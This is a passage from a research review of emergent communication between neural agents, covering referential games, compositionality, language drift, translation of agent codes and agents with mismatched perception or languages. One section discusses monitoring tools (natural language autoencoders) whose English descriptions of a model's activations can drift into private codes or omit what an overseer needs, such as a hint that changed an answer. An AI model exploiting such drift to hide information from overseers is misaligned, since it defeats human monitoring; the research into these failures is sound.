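Topographic similarity also penalises synonyms. Ben Zion and colleagues point out that several quite different captions can fit the same image, and the distance between those captions lowers the score. For photographs, the score depends on how distance between images is measured. Levy and colleagues, for example, compare the encoder's lists of numbers, so a code for brightness could score well if brightness affects those lists. Codes with similar scores can also differ greatly in meaning. In the experiment with handwritten digits, topographic similarity was about 0.36 for both kinds of agent, but the variance among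 images that shared a message was 64% lower than under random grouping for agents trained to reconstruct the image, and only 31% lower for agents trained to pick the target.

### Compositional codes

Code A is compositional, meaning that parts of the message stand for parts of the meaning, as "red" and "circle" do in English. Many researchers once hoped that agents would invent such codes by themselves. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, had one agent ask about attributes of an object that only the other could see. The agents reached nearly perfect accuracy, but if the vocabulary was large enough, the answering agent ignored the questions and gave every object its own symbol. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) gives an example of such a code, in which "1" means a solid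 purple square and "2" means a solid purple circle, so knowing the first symbol doesn't help anyone work out the second. Kottur and colleagues had to restrict the agents step by step to push them towards a compositional code.

Researchers want compositional codes partly because they should extend to new combinations. Someone who knows "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" can understand "blue square" the first time. But agents apparently don't need compositionality for this. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues' *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) introduced two new measures of compositionality, which mostly behaved like topographic similarity, and found that a code's compositionality didn't predict how well the agents handled new combinations. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) tested hand-written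 codes and found that some non-compositional ones were as easy to learn as compositional ones, or easier. It suggests that researchers should aim directly for properties such as fast learning. Ben Zion and colleagues' later results fit these findings, since topographic similarity had a slightly negative correlation with accuracy (−0.24) among their reconstruction agents on the shapes.

### Messages that inform and messages that change behaviour

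All of these measures assess the speaker's messages but not the listener's response. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, where a message depends on what its sender sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what its recipient does. They found a case where agents learned to signal even though no agent was listening.

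In one experiment, two agents exchanged symbols and then each chose an action in a game with new random payoffs every round, which both could see. One agent's symbols came to predict its own next action, as if it were announcing its plans. The researchers then trained agents whose messages were replaced with random symbols before delivery, so that nothing an agent sent could affect its partner. The symbols these agents sent predicted their actions about as well (the relationship measured 0.198 with random messages delivered and 0.202 with real ones, where 0 means no relationship). Messages and actions were correlated by accident, because a single network produced both. With separate networks, the figure fell to 0.028.

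Lowe and colleagues recommend a causal test for listening, by changing the message while keeping everything else in the round the same and measuring how much the recipient's choice of action changes. The message made almost no difference in 89% of rounds in their smallest game and 99.9% in their largest. Switching off the messages is a less reliable test, because a neural network may do badly on any unfamiliar input, even if it learned nothing from the messages. Peters and colleagues define positive listening more broadly, to include an agent that processes a message and then disregards it, but this would be much harder to detect from behaviour.

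In a referential game, the listener can't beat the best no-message score unless it uses the messages, so Lowe and colleagues accept accuracy as an adequate measure of whether it does. But accuracy doesn't show which part of a message the listener uses. Suppose eight symbols of a ten-symbol message vary with the species of animal, and the listener uses only the other two, which encode the background. An observer who compared messages with pictures would probably conclude that the agents were communicating about animals. Changing one symbol at a time would show that only the two background symbols affect the listener's choices.

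### The relabelling argument

An outsider can misread a code even if it is well structured and the listener uses all of it. Suppose a speaker and a listener play well in ordinary English. An engineer then makes the speaker swap the phrases "stripes" and "long neck" in every message, and makes the listener swap them back before interpreting it. The pair will succeed exactly as often as before, but a person who reads "stripes" will pick the zebra when the target is the giraffe.

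The same works for any permutation of the messages. If *S* is the speaker, *L* the listener and σ the permutation, then

$$(L\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ S)=L\circ S$$

because σ<sup>−1</sup> undoes σ. Accuracy, reward and reconstruction error depend only on what goes into the pair and what comes out, so none of them can change. Topographic similarity doesn't change either if the engineer swaps individual symbols throughout the code, since the distances between messages stay the same. This is Lewis's point about signalling systems, applied to a pair whose messages look like English.

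Denamganaï uses the argument to assess natural language autoencoders, which are meant to help people monitor a language model. One model, the verbaliser, takes an activation (a list of numbers from inside the monitored model at one point in its processing) and describes it in English. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the two models are a speaker and listener in a reconstruction game. A human overseer who reads the descriptions is a new listener that neither model trained with.

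Denamganaï proves that relabelling leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, but an overseer's success depends on the words meaning the same to the overseer as to the pair. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that the descriptions are true when read as English. The proof doesn't show that real autoencoders have misleading codes. Pairs that start from English may keep most of it, and good reconstruction and readable descriptions may often go together.

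To find out, Denamganaï tested published autoencoders for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on 96 and 93 conversations respectively. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then made up to eight false versions of each by altering one or two claims, for instance changing a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one. Other programs, standing in for a human overseer, read the verbaliser's description and ranked the accounts. A reader can sometimes spot the true account without any evidence, because the false ones are all edits of it. Denamganaï therefore also gave each reader a description of the wrong conversation, and calculated

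$$\text{gain}=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

where *s* is the share of false accounts that the reader ranked below the true one, and $s_0$ is the same share with the wrong description. For a language model reading the descriptions of Qwen's activations, *s* was 0.615 and $s_0$ was 0.563, so the gain was 12%.

On Gemma the gain was about 25%. With the transcript instead, the same reader gained between 92% and 100%, partly because Denamganaï kept only false accounts that a model with the transcript had rejected. An easier task was to pick the account that matched a conversation when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. Most readers of the Qwen descriptions gained between 58% and 74% on this task. The descriptions evidently conveyed a conversation's general subject but lost most of the detail that separates a true account from a similar false one.

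One possible reason is that each verbaliser and its reconstructor share a private code. Denamganaï tested for this by using the reconstructors as readers. If Qwen's pair shared a code, Qwen's reconstructor should have understood the descriptions better than Gemma's did, but it had no advantage. Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage of 12 percentage points with its own partner's descriptions, but did worse than Qwen's when the true descriptions were paraphrased. Both autoencoders failed to separate true descriptions from false ones, so private codes can't be the main cause. Denamganaï conjectures that the cause is the training game, in which no description ever has to rule out a close alternative. That would resemble games with random distractors, where a code that separates giraffes from fire hydrants is good enough.

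In a second experiment, the monitored model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. The transcript couldn't show whether the hint had changed the answer, but Denamganaï knew because the model had also answered without the hint. A simple classifier could detect the change from the activations, ranking a changed answer above an unchanged one 73% of the time on one set of questions for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. But none of the hundreds of English descriptions of those activations mentioned a hint, and the programs that read them gained at most 8%.

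### Language drift

When a model trains only for success in the game, its words can drift away from ordinary usage. This language drift can turn a speaker that starts with good English into one that only its partner understands. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Angeliki Lazaridou, Anna Potapenko and Olivier Tieleman, 2020) describes three forms of it.

Structural drift affects the form of the language, so "a giraffe beside a tree" might become "giraffe giraffe tree beside". In semantic drift, the sentence stays fluent but some of its words have changed meaning, so it no longer fits the picture. The speaker describes the giraffe as "a zebra by a fence", for example, and the listener has learned to choose the giraffe. Pragmatic drift is harder to notice. The speaker might say "an animal outdoors" when the target is the giraffe and "an animal on grass" when it is the zebra.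 Both phrases are good English and true of both animals, so a person would have to guess which one is meant, but the agents have learned which phrase goes with which animal.

Drift can happen even when the listener's task has nothing to do with English as such. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela had one agent translate French into English and another translate that English into German. When they rewarded the pair only for the German, the English deteriorated. Denamganaï cites a similar result from Zhang and Turner's experiment with a natural language autoencoder. During the reward-based phase of training, the share of its claims that a language model judged plausible fell from 21% to 7.6%. Zhang and Turner also started a second autoencoder off with implausible descriptions. Only 0.7% of its claims ended up plausible, but its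 reconstructions accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, nearly as much as the first one's 70%.

One remedy is to keep teaching the speaker ordinary language while it plays. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this in their 2016 game by alternating rounds with a labelling task that taught the speaker the conventional names of 100 kinds of object. The agents still communicated perfectly, and many of their symbols now matched the labels. Lee, Cho and Kiela instead added two constraints to the training, which worked best together. One rewarded English to which an ordinary language model assigns a high probability, which protects the grammar but would allow "a zebra by a fence" for a picture of something else. The other protects the meaning by tying the English to a matching image.

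Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman had the speaker choose among captions written by a model that the game didn't alter. This keeps the speaker's language grammatical and, if the captions are accurate, true, but the speaker and listener can still develop a private use for a true caption. This kind of pragmatic drift comes from two agents adapting to each other, so the obvious way to detect it is to test the speaker with a listener that hasn't adapted. Denamganaï mentions Off-Belief Learning, a training method that is meant to prevent private conventions by training agents to use signals that an unfamiliar partner could interpret.

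### Translating a code into English

Earlier attempts to translate agents' invented codes into English relied on examples that paired a message with an English description of the same image. Levy and colleagues instead gave their translation program a collection of messages from their photograph games and a separate collection of English captions, without indicating which caption went with which message.

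The program started from a language model trained on a large amount of English, and the researchers then trained it on the messages as well. In the last stage it learned by back-translation. It translated a caption into the agents' code, translated the result back into English, and adjusted its parameters to bring the outcome closer to the original caption. It did the same starting from messages. This can work because the captions and messages share patterns. If photographs of people on surfboards are frequent and usually include waves, the words for surfboards and waves should often occur together, and so should the corresponding symbols. Relabelling the symbols would not change these patterns, so the translator doesn't depend on the symbols having any particular form. However, it has little evidence for telling two concepts apart when they occur in similar patterns.

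The main score was BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human reference, here the best match among five captions of the photograph. The results depended on which distractors the agents had trained with:

| Distractors in the agents' game | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One from each of several other categories | 9.2 |
| Same category as the target | 7.4 |
| Random | 6.9 |
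| Same broad group as the target | 6.1 |
| Untrained agents, for comparison | 0.07 |

These scores are low by the standards of modern translation, but the same method scored only 5.7 when translating Chinese captions into English, using a smaller collection of captions. Levy and colleagues also used a program that rates how well a text fits an image. The best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.29 for human captions and 0.15 for translations of the untrained agents' messages. The translations tended to get the main subject right but sometimes added things that weren't in the photograph, in one case "and a mouse". The researchers think the translation program was padding its output to the usual length of a caption.

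The untrained agents are a fairly weak comparison, since the program produced poor English from their messages. A stricter test would score each translation against the captions of a different photograph, much as Denamganaï gave readers the wrong description. That would separate information specific to the image from phrases that suit many photographs.

The program learned its English from captions, so it turns any message into something like a caption. If Levy and colleagues are right that some of their agents were signalling simple features such as object size and background, a message that meant "large object, bright background" might come out as "a giraffe standing in a field", because such pictures often show that. The translation would be fluent and often correct, but it would mislead the reader about what the agents were communicating. As a check that could expose this, the researchers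 propose that future work translate a message into English and back into the code, then test whether the original listener can still find the target.

A translator also has to learn each new pair's code from scratch. Levy and colleagues trained agents several times on the same game and tested the translations on the same photographs. The photographs whose messages translated well differed from pair to pair, which they take as evidence that each pair had developed a different code.

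## Agents that perceive the same image differently

If both agents use the same visual encoder, the listener can detect anything the speaker detects in a photograph, including quirks of the pixels that no person would notice. Agents with different senses or encoders can only base their code on features that both can detect, and they have to discover which features those are while they learn the code.

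### Different senses

In *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues, 2017), the speaker saw a photograph of a mammal, and the listener had a short written description of every species in the game. The listener had to pick the description that matched the photograph. A message about the brightness of one corner of the photograph would not help the listener, who had only text.

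The agents exchanged strings of zeros and ones, 32 digits long in the standard version. The listener could reply to each message and decided when to stop and choose a description, up to a limit of ten exchanges. With 60 familiar species, its first choice was right in 86.0% of rounds, and the right description was among its top six in 96.6%. For ten species held back from training, the right description was among its top seven of 70 in up to 45% of rounds, compared with 10% for guessing.

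Longer messages made little difference for familiar species but helped a lot with new ones. Evtimova and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a short message forces the agents to specialise in the species they train on, while a long one leaves room to describe features that a new animal might share. Photographs of insects were harder still. The agents scored 16.9% on them, and 27.4% when the listener's network could focus on particular words in a description.

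The agents talked for longer about species that a separate image classifier scored lower on (the correlation between score and conversation length was −0.81). Even so, the listener was right more often after short conversations, so the extra exchanges did not fully make up for the difficulty. As a conversation went on, the listener's messages became more predictable and the speaker's less so. Evtimova and colleagues conjecture that the listener was asking narrower questions, which were harder for the speaker to answer, but they didn't work out what any of the messages meant.

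Without a comparison pair that shares a sense, this experiment can't show what the difference in senses costs. Naomi Pitzer and Daniela Mihai include such a pair in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*. Their speaker hears a sound, and the listener has to find the matching image. In one version, each of six shapes has its own type of sound wave. In another, real recordings go with photographs, for example a barking dog with a wolf. The comparison pair plays the same game with sounds on both sides. These are the best accuracies the pairs reached at each message length, where guessing would give about 17%:

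| Bits per message | Sound to image | Sound to sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 81% | 82% |
| 30 | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 85% | 87% |

With one bit, both pairs score close to 33%, the most a single one-bit message allows with six classes. They could have exchanged several such messages, but apparently gained almost nothing from doing so. A gap appears at five bits and has nearly closed at ten. Five bits make 32 different messages, so the sound-to-image pair had more than enough for six classes. Pitzer and Mihai suggest that the mismatch acts like noise on a telephone line, which a longer message can overcome.

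The gap at five bits comes from a single comparison between best runs, with no measure of how much runs vary. The sound-only pair did worse with ten bits than with five, although it could have ignored the extra bits, so luck or training difficulties may account for about five points. The listener's uncertainty is better evidence. At every message length, the listener that saw images spread its probability over more candidates than the one that heard sounds, and at five bits its uncertainty was twice as high (1.06 against 0.53).

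Pitzer and Mihai also flipped individual bits in ten-bit messages to see which mattered. Flipping bits that varied from message to message had little effect on accuracy, especially in the sound-to-image pair, but flipping bits that almost always had the same value reduced it sharply. For the heart, changing the last bit from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to chance. That bit was also 0 for the other shapes, so it did not mean "heart". The researchers conclude that a bit's role depends on the pattern around it.

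There is a simpler explanation for the heart. A bit that is 0 for every shape can't help the listener tell shapes apart. Flipping it produces a message that the listener has rarely or never received, so accuracy may drop only because the message is unfamiliar. Lowe and colleagues gave the same warning about switching messages off. The test shows that the listener is sensitive to the bit, but not that the bit carries information.

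The speaker's messages also contained information that was useless to the listener. The speaker tended to send similar messages for low-pitched sounds, even when the listener saw only images. In the experiment with shapes, pitch was random, so it did not help identify the target. Someone who studied only the speaker might have concluded that the agents were communicating about pitch.

### Same sense, different habits

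Two agents that both see pictures may still notice different things. In extreme cases, the listener is colour-blind or gets a greyscale, blurred or cropped picture, and the speaker has to learn to allow for it. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) studied milder differences, which they could control exactly, in *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*.

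The pictures showed 64 kinds of object, one for each combination of four colours, four sizes and four shapes. Before the game, the researchers trained each agent's visual encoder to name the object in a picture. Normally, the correct answer for a tiny red cylinder would give "tiny red cylinder" 100% of the weight. To create a colour bias, they gave that answer 40% and divided the other 60% among the other 15 red objects. The encoder then produced similar lists of numbers for all red objects. They used the same method to make encoders with a size bias, a shape bias and a bias towards all three attributes. An encoder trained without this change already had a strong colour bias, perhaps because colour is directly available in the pixel values.

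The agents then learned to play with two distractors, while their encoders stayed frozen. Ohmer and colleagues measured how much the messages conveyed about an attribute *a* as

$$E_a=1-\frac{H(a\mid m)}{H(a)}$$

where *H*(*a*) is the uncertainty about the attribute before the message and *H*(*a*|*m*) is the uncertainty that remains after it. The score is 0 if messages are uninformative about the attribute and 1 if they settle it. When both agents had the same bias, the average was 0.868 for attributes that their vision emphasised and 0.468 for the others. Messages of three symbols from a vocabulary of four were enough to give each of the 64 objects its own name. The agents nevertheless used one message for several objects that looked alike to them, and still won between 91.4% and 96.8% of rounds, because two random distractors seldom expose a vague message.

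The speaker's bias affected the code more than the listener's. When only the speaker had a bias, the information in the messages differed by 0.103 on average from that of a pair in which both had it, compared with 0.194 when only the listener had it. This makes sense, because a speaker can't easily talk about a distinction that its own encoder blurs. But speakers also adapted to their listeners. A speaker that saw all three attributes well talked mostly about colour when its partner was an ordinary, colour-biased agent.

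Ohmer and colleagues then let the encoders change during the game, and found that the language also affected how the agents perceived objects. An ordinary listener that learned a code about shape became better at distinguishing shapes. The two agents' representations of the objects also grew more alike, unless both started with a colour bias. The agents kept practising the original naming task during the game. Without that practice, an agent still got better at seeing what its partner talked about, but its overall representation of the objects did not improve.

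### Different pretrained encoders

Robots or cars from different makers would probably differ by more than a single bias. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) tested seven widely used vision networks in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*. Five were built differently but had learned to name objects in the same large photograph collection. A sixth had learned from another collection, and the seventh had learned without labels. The networks stayed frozen, and training changed only a small layer added to each. In the speaker, this layer turns the network's output into a message, and in the listener it puts the candidate images into a form that can be compared with the message.

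The message was a list of 16 or 64 numbers instead of symbols, so gradients could pass straight through it. In the "community", all seven networks acted as both speakers and listeners, and training paired them at random. These are the accuracies with 64-number messages:

| Test photographs | Same network | Different networks | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
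| Unfamiliar categories | 94.8% | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| All candidates from one category | 47.4% | 48.6% | 36.5% |
| Scenes | 100% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| Faces | 98.1% | 48.1% | 38.3% |
| Small, blurry photographs | 80.5% | 25.8% | 27.8% |

Guessing would give 3.1% accuracy when all candidates come from one category, and 1.6% otherwise. Giving the agents different networks does not reduce accuracy on familiar categories, but it halves accuracy on faces, even though the agents use exactly the same code. A test on the kind of photograph that the agents trained with would not have shown this drop.

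Mahaut and colleagues conjecture that different networks are less likely to settle on the fine, low-level features that distinguish one face from another. A more general reason may be that the added layers learn to translate between two networks using the training photographs, and nothing ensures that the translation holds for other pictures. Two copies of one network represent an unfamiliar picture in the same way, so they need less translation.

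The added layers helped the agents communicate. Mahaut and colleagues tried a version without them, in which the speaker sorted images into clusters and named the target's cluster. Pairs with the same network succeeded in 49.8% of rounds, but pairs with different networks barely beat chance, whichever method the researchers used to match the clusters.

Results from messages made of numbers may not carry over to symbols. When the speaker had to send one of 256 symbols, accuracy on familiar categories fell to 78.2% for identical networks, 71.1% for different ones and 62.4% for the community. With messages of ten symbols and REINFORCE training, accuracy never rose above chance. Chaabouni and colleagues succeeded with ten symbols and the same training method, so the failure may be due to details of the training rather than the mismatch between networks.

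### Meeting a new partner

In cross-play, researchers test an agent with a partner it did not train with. Pitzer and Mihai took the speaker that had learned to communicate with an image listener and paired it with the listener from the sound-only pair. Both agents now heard sounds, but accuracy was 9.2%. They describe this as random guessing, but guessing would give 17%, so the listener was probably misreading some messages in a consistent way.

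They attribute the failure to training in "different perceptual worlds". But two pairs that learned their codes separately would probably misunderstand each other even if all four agents had identical senses, as in Lewis's game. Isolating the effect of the senses would require a comparison with a speaker and listener from two separate sound-only pairs.

Further training on the new partnership, known as fine-tuning, repaired most of the damage:

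| Passes through the training data | Old listener (images) | New listener (sounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| 15 | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 20 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 71.2% | 84.2% |

After 15 passes, the speaker could communicate fairly well with both listeners. Accuracy with the new listener jumped after the first exchange of messages, and Pitzer and Mihai suggest that the speaker may be able to identify the listener from its reply. With more training, the speaker got better with the new listener but worse with the old one.

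Mahaut and colleagues avoided this trade-off by freezing an existing pair or community, so that its code stayed the same, then adding an agent with a different network and training only the newcomer's added layer. With 64-number messages, every newcomer reached at least 90% accuracy, whether it joined as a speaker or a listener. Four networks not used in the earlier experiments exceeded 95% after one pass through about 45,000 photographs. Learning the existing code was faster than training an enlarged community from scratch.

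A newcomer can do this only if the community shares one code. Mahaut and colleagues found that speakers from one community sent very similar messages for the same photograph, although each speaker could have had its own code and the listeners could have learned all seven. Speakers from separately trained pairs sent messages for the same photograph that differed about as much as one speaker's messages for two unrelated photographs. The researchers also trained a simple program to recognise 52 new categories from one speaker's messages, then tested it on messages from the other speakers in the community. It was right between 83% and 90% of the time on average, about as often as with the speaker it had learned from.

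### Agreeing without a shared reward

In all these experiments, the agents learn from a common measure of success. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, removed it. Their agents receive no reward for being understood, and no gradient passes between them. This is therefore not a standard referential game, although the researchers test the finished code in a similar way. Each agent has a frozen visual encoder and a small language network that starts out random. A caption is five symbols from a vocabulary of 100. One round goes as follows:

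1. Both agents see the same photograph, but the program crops and flips it differently for each.
2. The speaker proposes a caption *c*\*.
3. The listener produces its own caption *c* for its own view.
4. The listener compares how well the two captions fit what it sees, and accepts the speaker's caption with probability *r*.
5. The caption that wins becomes a training example for the listener, which learns to produce it for that photograph.

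After a pass through all the photographs, the agents swap roles. The probability of acceptance is

$$r=\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(h\mid c^*)}{p(h\mid c)}\right)$$

where *h* is the list of numbers that represents the listener's own view, and *p*(*h*|*c*) is how likely the listener's network considers such a view, given the caption. If the speaker's caption fits at least as well as the listener's own, the listener always accepts it. If it makes the view half as likely, the listener accepts it half the time. The rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method of drawing samples from a probability distribution. Here it is only an approximation, and a poor one at the start, when the agents' networks are still random.

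Ochiai and colleagues compared three pairings of encoders. In one, both agents used the same DINOv2 encoder. In another, one agent had a smaller DINOv2. In the third, one agent had MAE, an encoder that learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The researchers measured the similarity of two encoders as Bouchacourt and Baroni had done, by checking whether they agree about which photographs are alike. To test the code, they had each agent use the other's captions, either to pick the right photograph for a caption or the right caption for a photograph, always out of ten:

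| Encoders | Similarity | Photograph from caption | Caption from photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and DINOv2 | 1.00 | 75.5% | 92.3% |
| DINOv2 and smaller DINOv2 | 0.42 | 62.0% | 87.6% |
| DINOv2 and MAE | 0.07 | 35.5% | 59.0% |

Picking the photograph is the same task as in a referential game, and it is a more reliable measure than picking the caption. Agents that accepted captions at random scored 10% at picking photographs, the rate for guessing, but 47.8% at picking captions.

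The mismatch also changed the number and breadth of the captions the agents shared. With the smaller DINOv2, the agents shared 39% fewer captions than with identical encoders, but each caption still covered a similarly narrow group of images. With MAE, they shared far fewer captions, and each covered a broad mixture of objects.

When Ochiai and colleagues paired a DINOv2 agent with an MAE agent, both agents' captions followed DINOv2's view of the images more closely. For each agent, they measured how closely its captions followed the similarities in its own encoder, and subtracted the same measure for its partner's encoder. The result was 0.077 for the DINOv2 agent and −0.037 for the MAE agent. The DINOv2 agent picked the right caption for a photograph 70.3% of the time when the MAE agent wrote the captions, while the MAE agent picked correctly from the DINOv2 agent's captions 47.7% of the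 time. The agents spoke equally often, so the speaker's advantage that Ohmer and colleagues found can't explain this imbalance. DINOv2 may separate everyday objects better. In the pairing with the smaller DINOv2, the captions favoured one encoder less strongly, and the two agents were equally accurate with each other's captions.

The acceptance rule turned out to be essential. The researchers replaced it with several alternatives in the pairing of the two DINOv2 encoders:

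| When the listener accepts a caption | Photograph from caption | Agreement between the agents' captions |
|---|---|---|
| According to fit with its own view (*r*) | 62.0% | 0.87 |
| According to a separate image–caption matching score | 38.3% | 0.72 |
| Always | 15.8% | 0.77 |
| At random, equally often as with *r* | 10.0% | 0.01 |
| Never | 9.8% | 0.04 |

Agents that accepted every caption agreed with each other well, but only because they used so few different captions. They used an average of 3.5 for 5,000 photographs, compared with 90.8 under the normal rule. A listener that copies every caption also copies the vague ones and repeats them when it becomes the speaker, and nothing in the exchange favours captions that fit the picture. This collapsed code would have counted as a success if agreement were the only measure.

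These results rest on three runs per condition. Ochiai and colleagues excluded a fourth run because the agents that accepted everything had collapsed to a single caption, one symbol repeated five times. That is an odd reason, since the comparison was meant to detect collapse. Excluding the run doesn't seem to inflate the main method's results, though, because the method did slightly better than average in it.

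Mahaut and colleagues found no significant relationship between how similar two encoders were and how well they communicated, but in Ochiai and colleagues' experiment every measure of communication between the agents fell as the encoders became less similar. At least two differences between the experiments could explain this. Mahaut and colleagues looked for the relationship on familiar categories, where almost every pair scored near 100%, so there was little variation to explain. Their agents also learned from a shared error signal, which adjusts both agents' added layers until the messages work. Ochiai and colleagues' listener can only accept or reject a caption, so an unfamiliar way of grouping images is harder to learn. Ochiai and colleagues also tested only three pairings, so some other property of MAE could have caused most of the decline.

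### When a difference helps

A mismatch can improve a code by ruling out shortcuts. Feng, An and Lu (2024), in *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*, trained agents on simple pictures of two shapes, one above, beside or diagonally above the other. They kept 20 of the 100 combinations of shapes and positions for testing. In one version, each combination had a single fixed picture. In another, the pictures varied in the size, angle and location of the shapes, but speaker and listener always saw the same picture of the target. In a third, each agent got its own picture of the same combination.

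Feng and colleagues trained some agents on varied pictures, always showing the speaker and listener the same one. These agents did well on new combinations when both still saw the same picture, but failed when each saw a different one. Agents trained on fixed pictures also failed that test. Agents that had seen different pictures from each other in training reached almost 80% accuracy with 20 candidates, where guessing gives 5%. The agents learned to communicate about positions only when details of the speaker's picture were no guide to the listener's.

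Dessì and colleagues' agents could cope with differing views at test time only if they had trained on them, but this training did not help them with new kinds of object. When both agents saw the same unaltered photograph from a category that was new to them, those trained on identical photographs scored 90.8%, and those trained on altered ones scored 72.0%.

Pretrained encoders may also gain less from training on altered images. When Mahaut and colleagues trained their agents on differently cropped, recoloured and blurred images, accuracy on unfamiliar categories fell from 94.8% to 61.2% for identical networks and from 82.2% to 53.1% for different ones. They think that the frozen networks already ignored such details, and that the small added layer could do little to adapt to the alterations. Even agents trained without altered images had failed to communicate about pure noise, which suggests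 that they weren't relying on a pixel code. However, the researchers tested the agents trained on altered images only on unaltered ones, a test that would also have made such training look harmful in Dessì and colleagues' experiment.

A partner with different strengths can also improve an agent's vision. In Ohmer and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary agent was good at seeing colour and worst at seeing shape. When its vision could change, a partner with a shape bias improved its overall representation of the objects the most. The score for how well the agent's vision reflects all three attributes rose from 0.439 before the game to 0.558 with a shape-biased partner and 0.525 with another ordinary agent. A colour-biased partner was not significantly better than an ordinary one.

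In another test, Ohmer and colleagues froze the encoders again, biased each agent towards two of the three attributes, and changed the game so that only two attributes mattered. Pairs did best when both agents were biased towards the two that mattered. They did particularly badly when both agents lacked a bias towards the same relevant attribute, and replacing one of them with an agent that had that bias improved the pair's score.

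## Agents that speak different languages

Two agents can see a picture the same way but share no words. If one knows English and the other Japanese, the picture can help them learn each other's words, much as a traveller can learn the word for bread when a baker points at a loaf.

### Learning a foreign language from pictures

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication*, built a game on this idea. An English-speaking agent sees a photograph and describes it in English, and a Japanese-speaking agent has to choose between that photograph and one distractor. The agents also swap roles. The English and Japanese captions come from separate sets of photographs, so the agents never see an English sentence next to its Japanese equivalent. Most translation programs of the time learned from such pairs, which are scarce for many languages.

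Each agent has an image encoder and a speaking network, which turns the encoder's list of numbers into a sentence in the agent's own language. A foreign-language encoder turns the other agent's sentence into a list of the same length.

The speaker learns its own language from human captions. Its loss for English is

$$J_{\text{speaker}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i,m)}\sum_t \log p(m_t\mid m_{<t},\,i)$$

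where *N* is the number of English training examples, *i* is a photograph, *m* is its human caption and $m_t$ is the caption's word number *t*. The loss is small if the speaker gives a high probability to each word, given the photograph and the words before it.

The listener compares its list for the message with its list for each candidate. If $d_k$ is the mean squared difference between the message's list and that of candidate *k*, the listener chooses candidate *k* with probability

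$$q_k=\frac{\exp(1/d_k)}{\sum_j \exp(1/d_j)}$$

and its loss is −log *q* for the target. Suppose the difference is 0.5 for the target and 1 for the distractor. The listener then gives the target a probability of 73%. If training reduces the target's difference to 0.25, the probability rises to 95%.

Training minimises the sum of the two losses in both languages. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax lets the speaker learn from the listener's loss as well as its own, so it can adjust its descriptions to suit the listener. The human captions keep those descriptions close to ordinary English.

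The agents learn to translate even though the training never rewards translation. Suppose the Japanese agent reads the English sentence "a dog catches a frisbee". The game has moved the agent's list for this sentence closer to its lists for photographs of dogs with frisbees, and its speaking network has already learned to turn such lists into Japanese. If the program passes the sentence's list to the speaking network, the network produces a Japanese description, as it would for a photograph.

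Good translation depends on each agent using the same image encoder for listening and speaking. When Lee and colleagues gave each agent two separate encoders, the agents did just as well in the game, but their translations became much worse. Each agent had learned to match foreign sentences to the lists of numbers from one encoder and to speak from those produced by the other.

### How well the agents translate

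In a simpler version of the game, the speaker sends a single word. Lee and colleagues used image-search results for 500 concepts in English, Spanish, German, French, Italian and Dutch, which make 15 language pairs. The agents' first choice of translation was right 56.4% of the time, against 53.0% for the best method that skipped the game and compared the pictures found for each word. When the right word only had to be among the top 20, the figures were 79.2% and 78.4%. Most of the agents' success therefore seems to come from the pictures and the pretrained network that processes them.

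The pictures could also mislead the agents. Most images for the English word "fox" showed a person, presumably because the search returned people with that surname. The images for the German "Fuchs" showed the animal. The German agent learned to place "fox" near "celebrity" and "girl". This would not hurt its score, because the target for "fox" in the English rounds was usually a person.

For whole sentences, the researchers used BLEU, the word-overlap score. These are the best results for each approach:

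| Translation task | Captions of similar photographs | Matching captions to photographs, no game | Agents in the game | Training on matched sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, one caption per photograph | 3.1 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 17.2 |
| German to English, one caption | 3.4 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 16.7 |
| English to German, five captions | 6.8 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| German to English, five captions | 14.8 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
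| English to Japanese, five captions | 32.2 | 33.1 | 35.3 | 38.6 |
| Japanese to English, five captions | 22.4 | 23.6 | 24.6 | 28.4 |

Agents trained with the game scored about one or two points higher than agents trained in a similar way without it. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that communication helps. They suspect it helps because the listener hears the speaker's own descriptions, which are more numerous and varied than the human captions. If so, much of the benefit comes from extra practice for the listener rather than from the two agents adapting to each other. In all six tasks, the best agents had a pretrained speaking network that stayed frozen during the game. In the Japanese tasks their image encoders were frozen too, so the speaker couldn't adapt to its listener at all.

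Pictures also give an agent little help translating sentences that aren't about anything visible. The agent translated a German news sentence about people swimming in the Dead Sea all year round as "a man is surfing in the ocean". Most of the words in such sentences were missing from its training captions.

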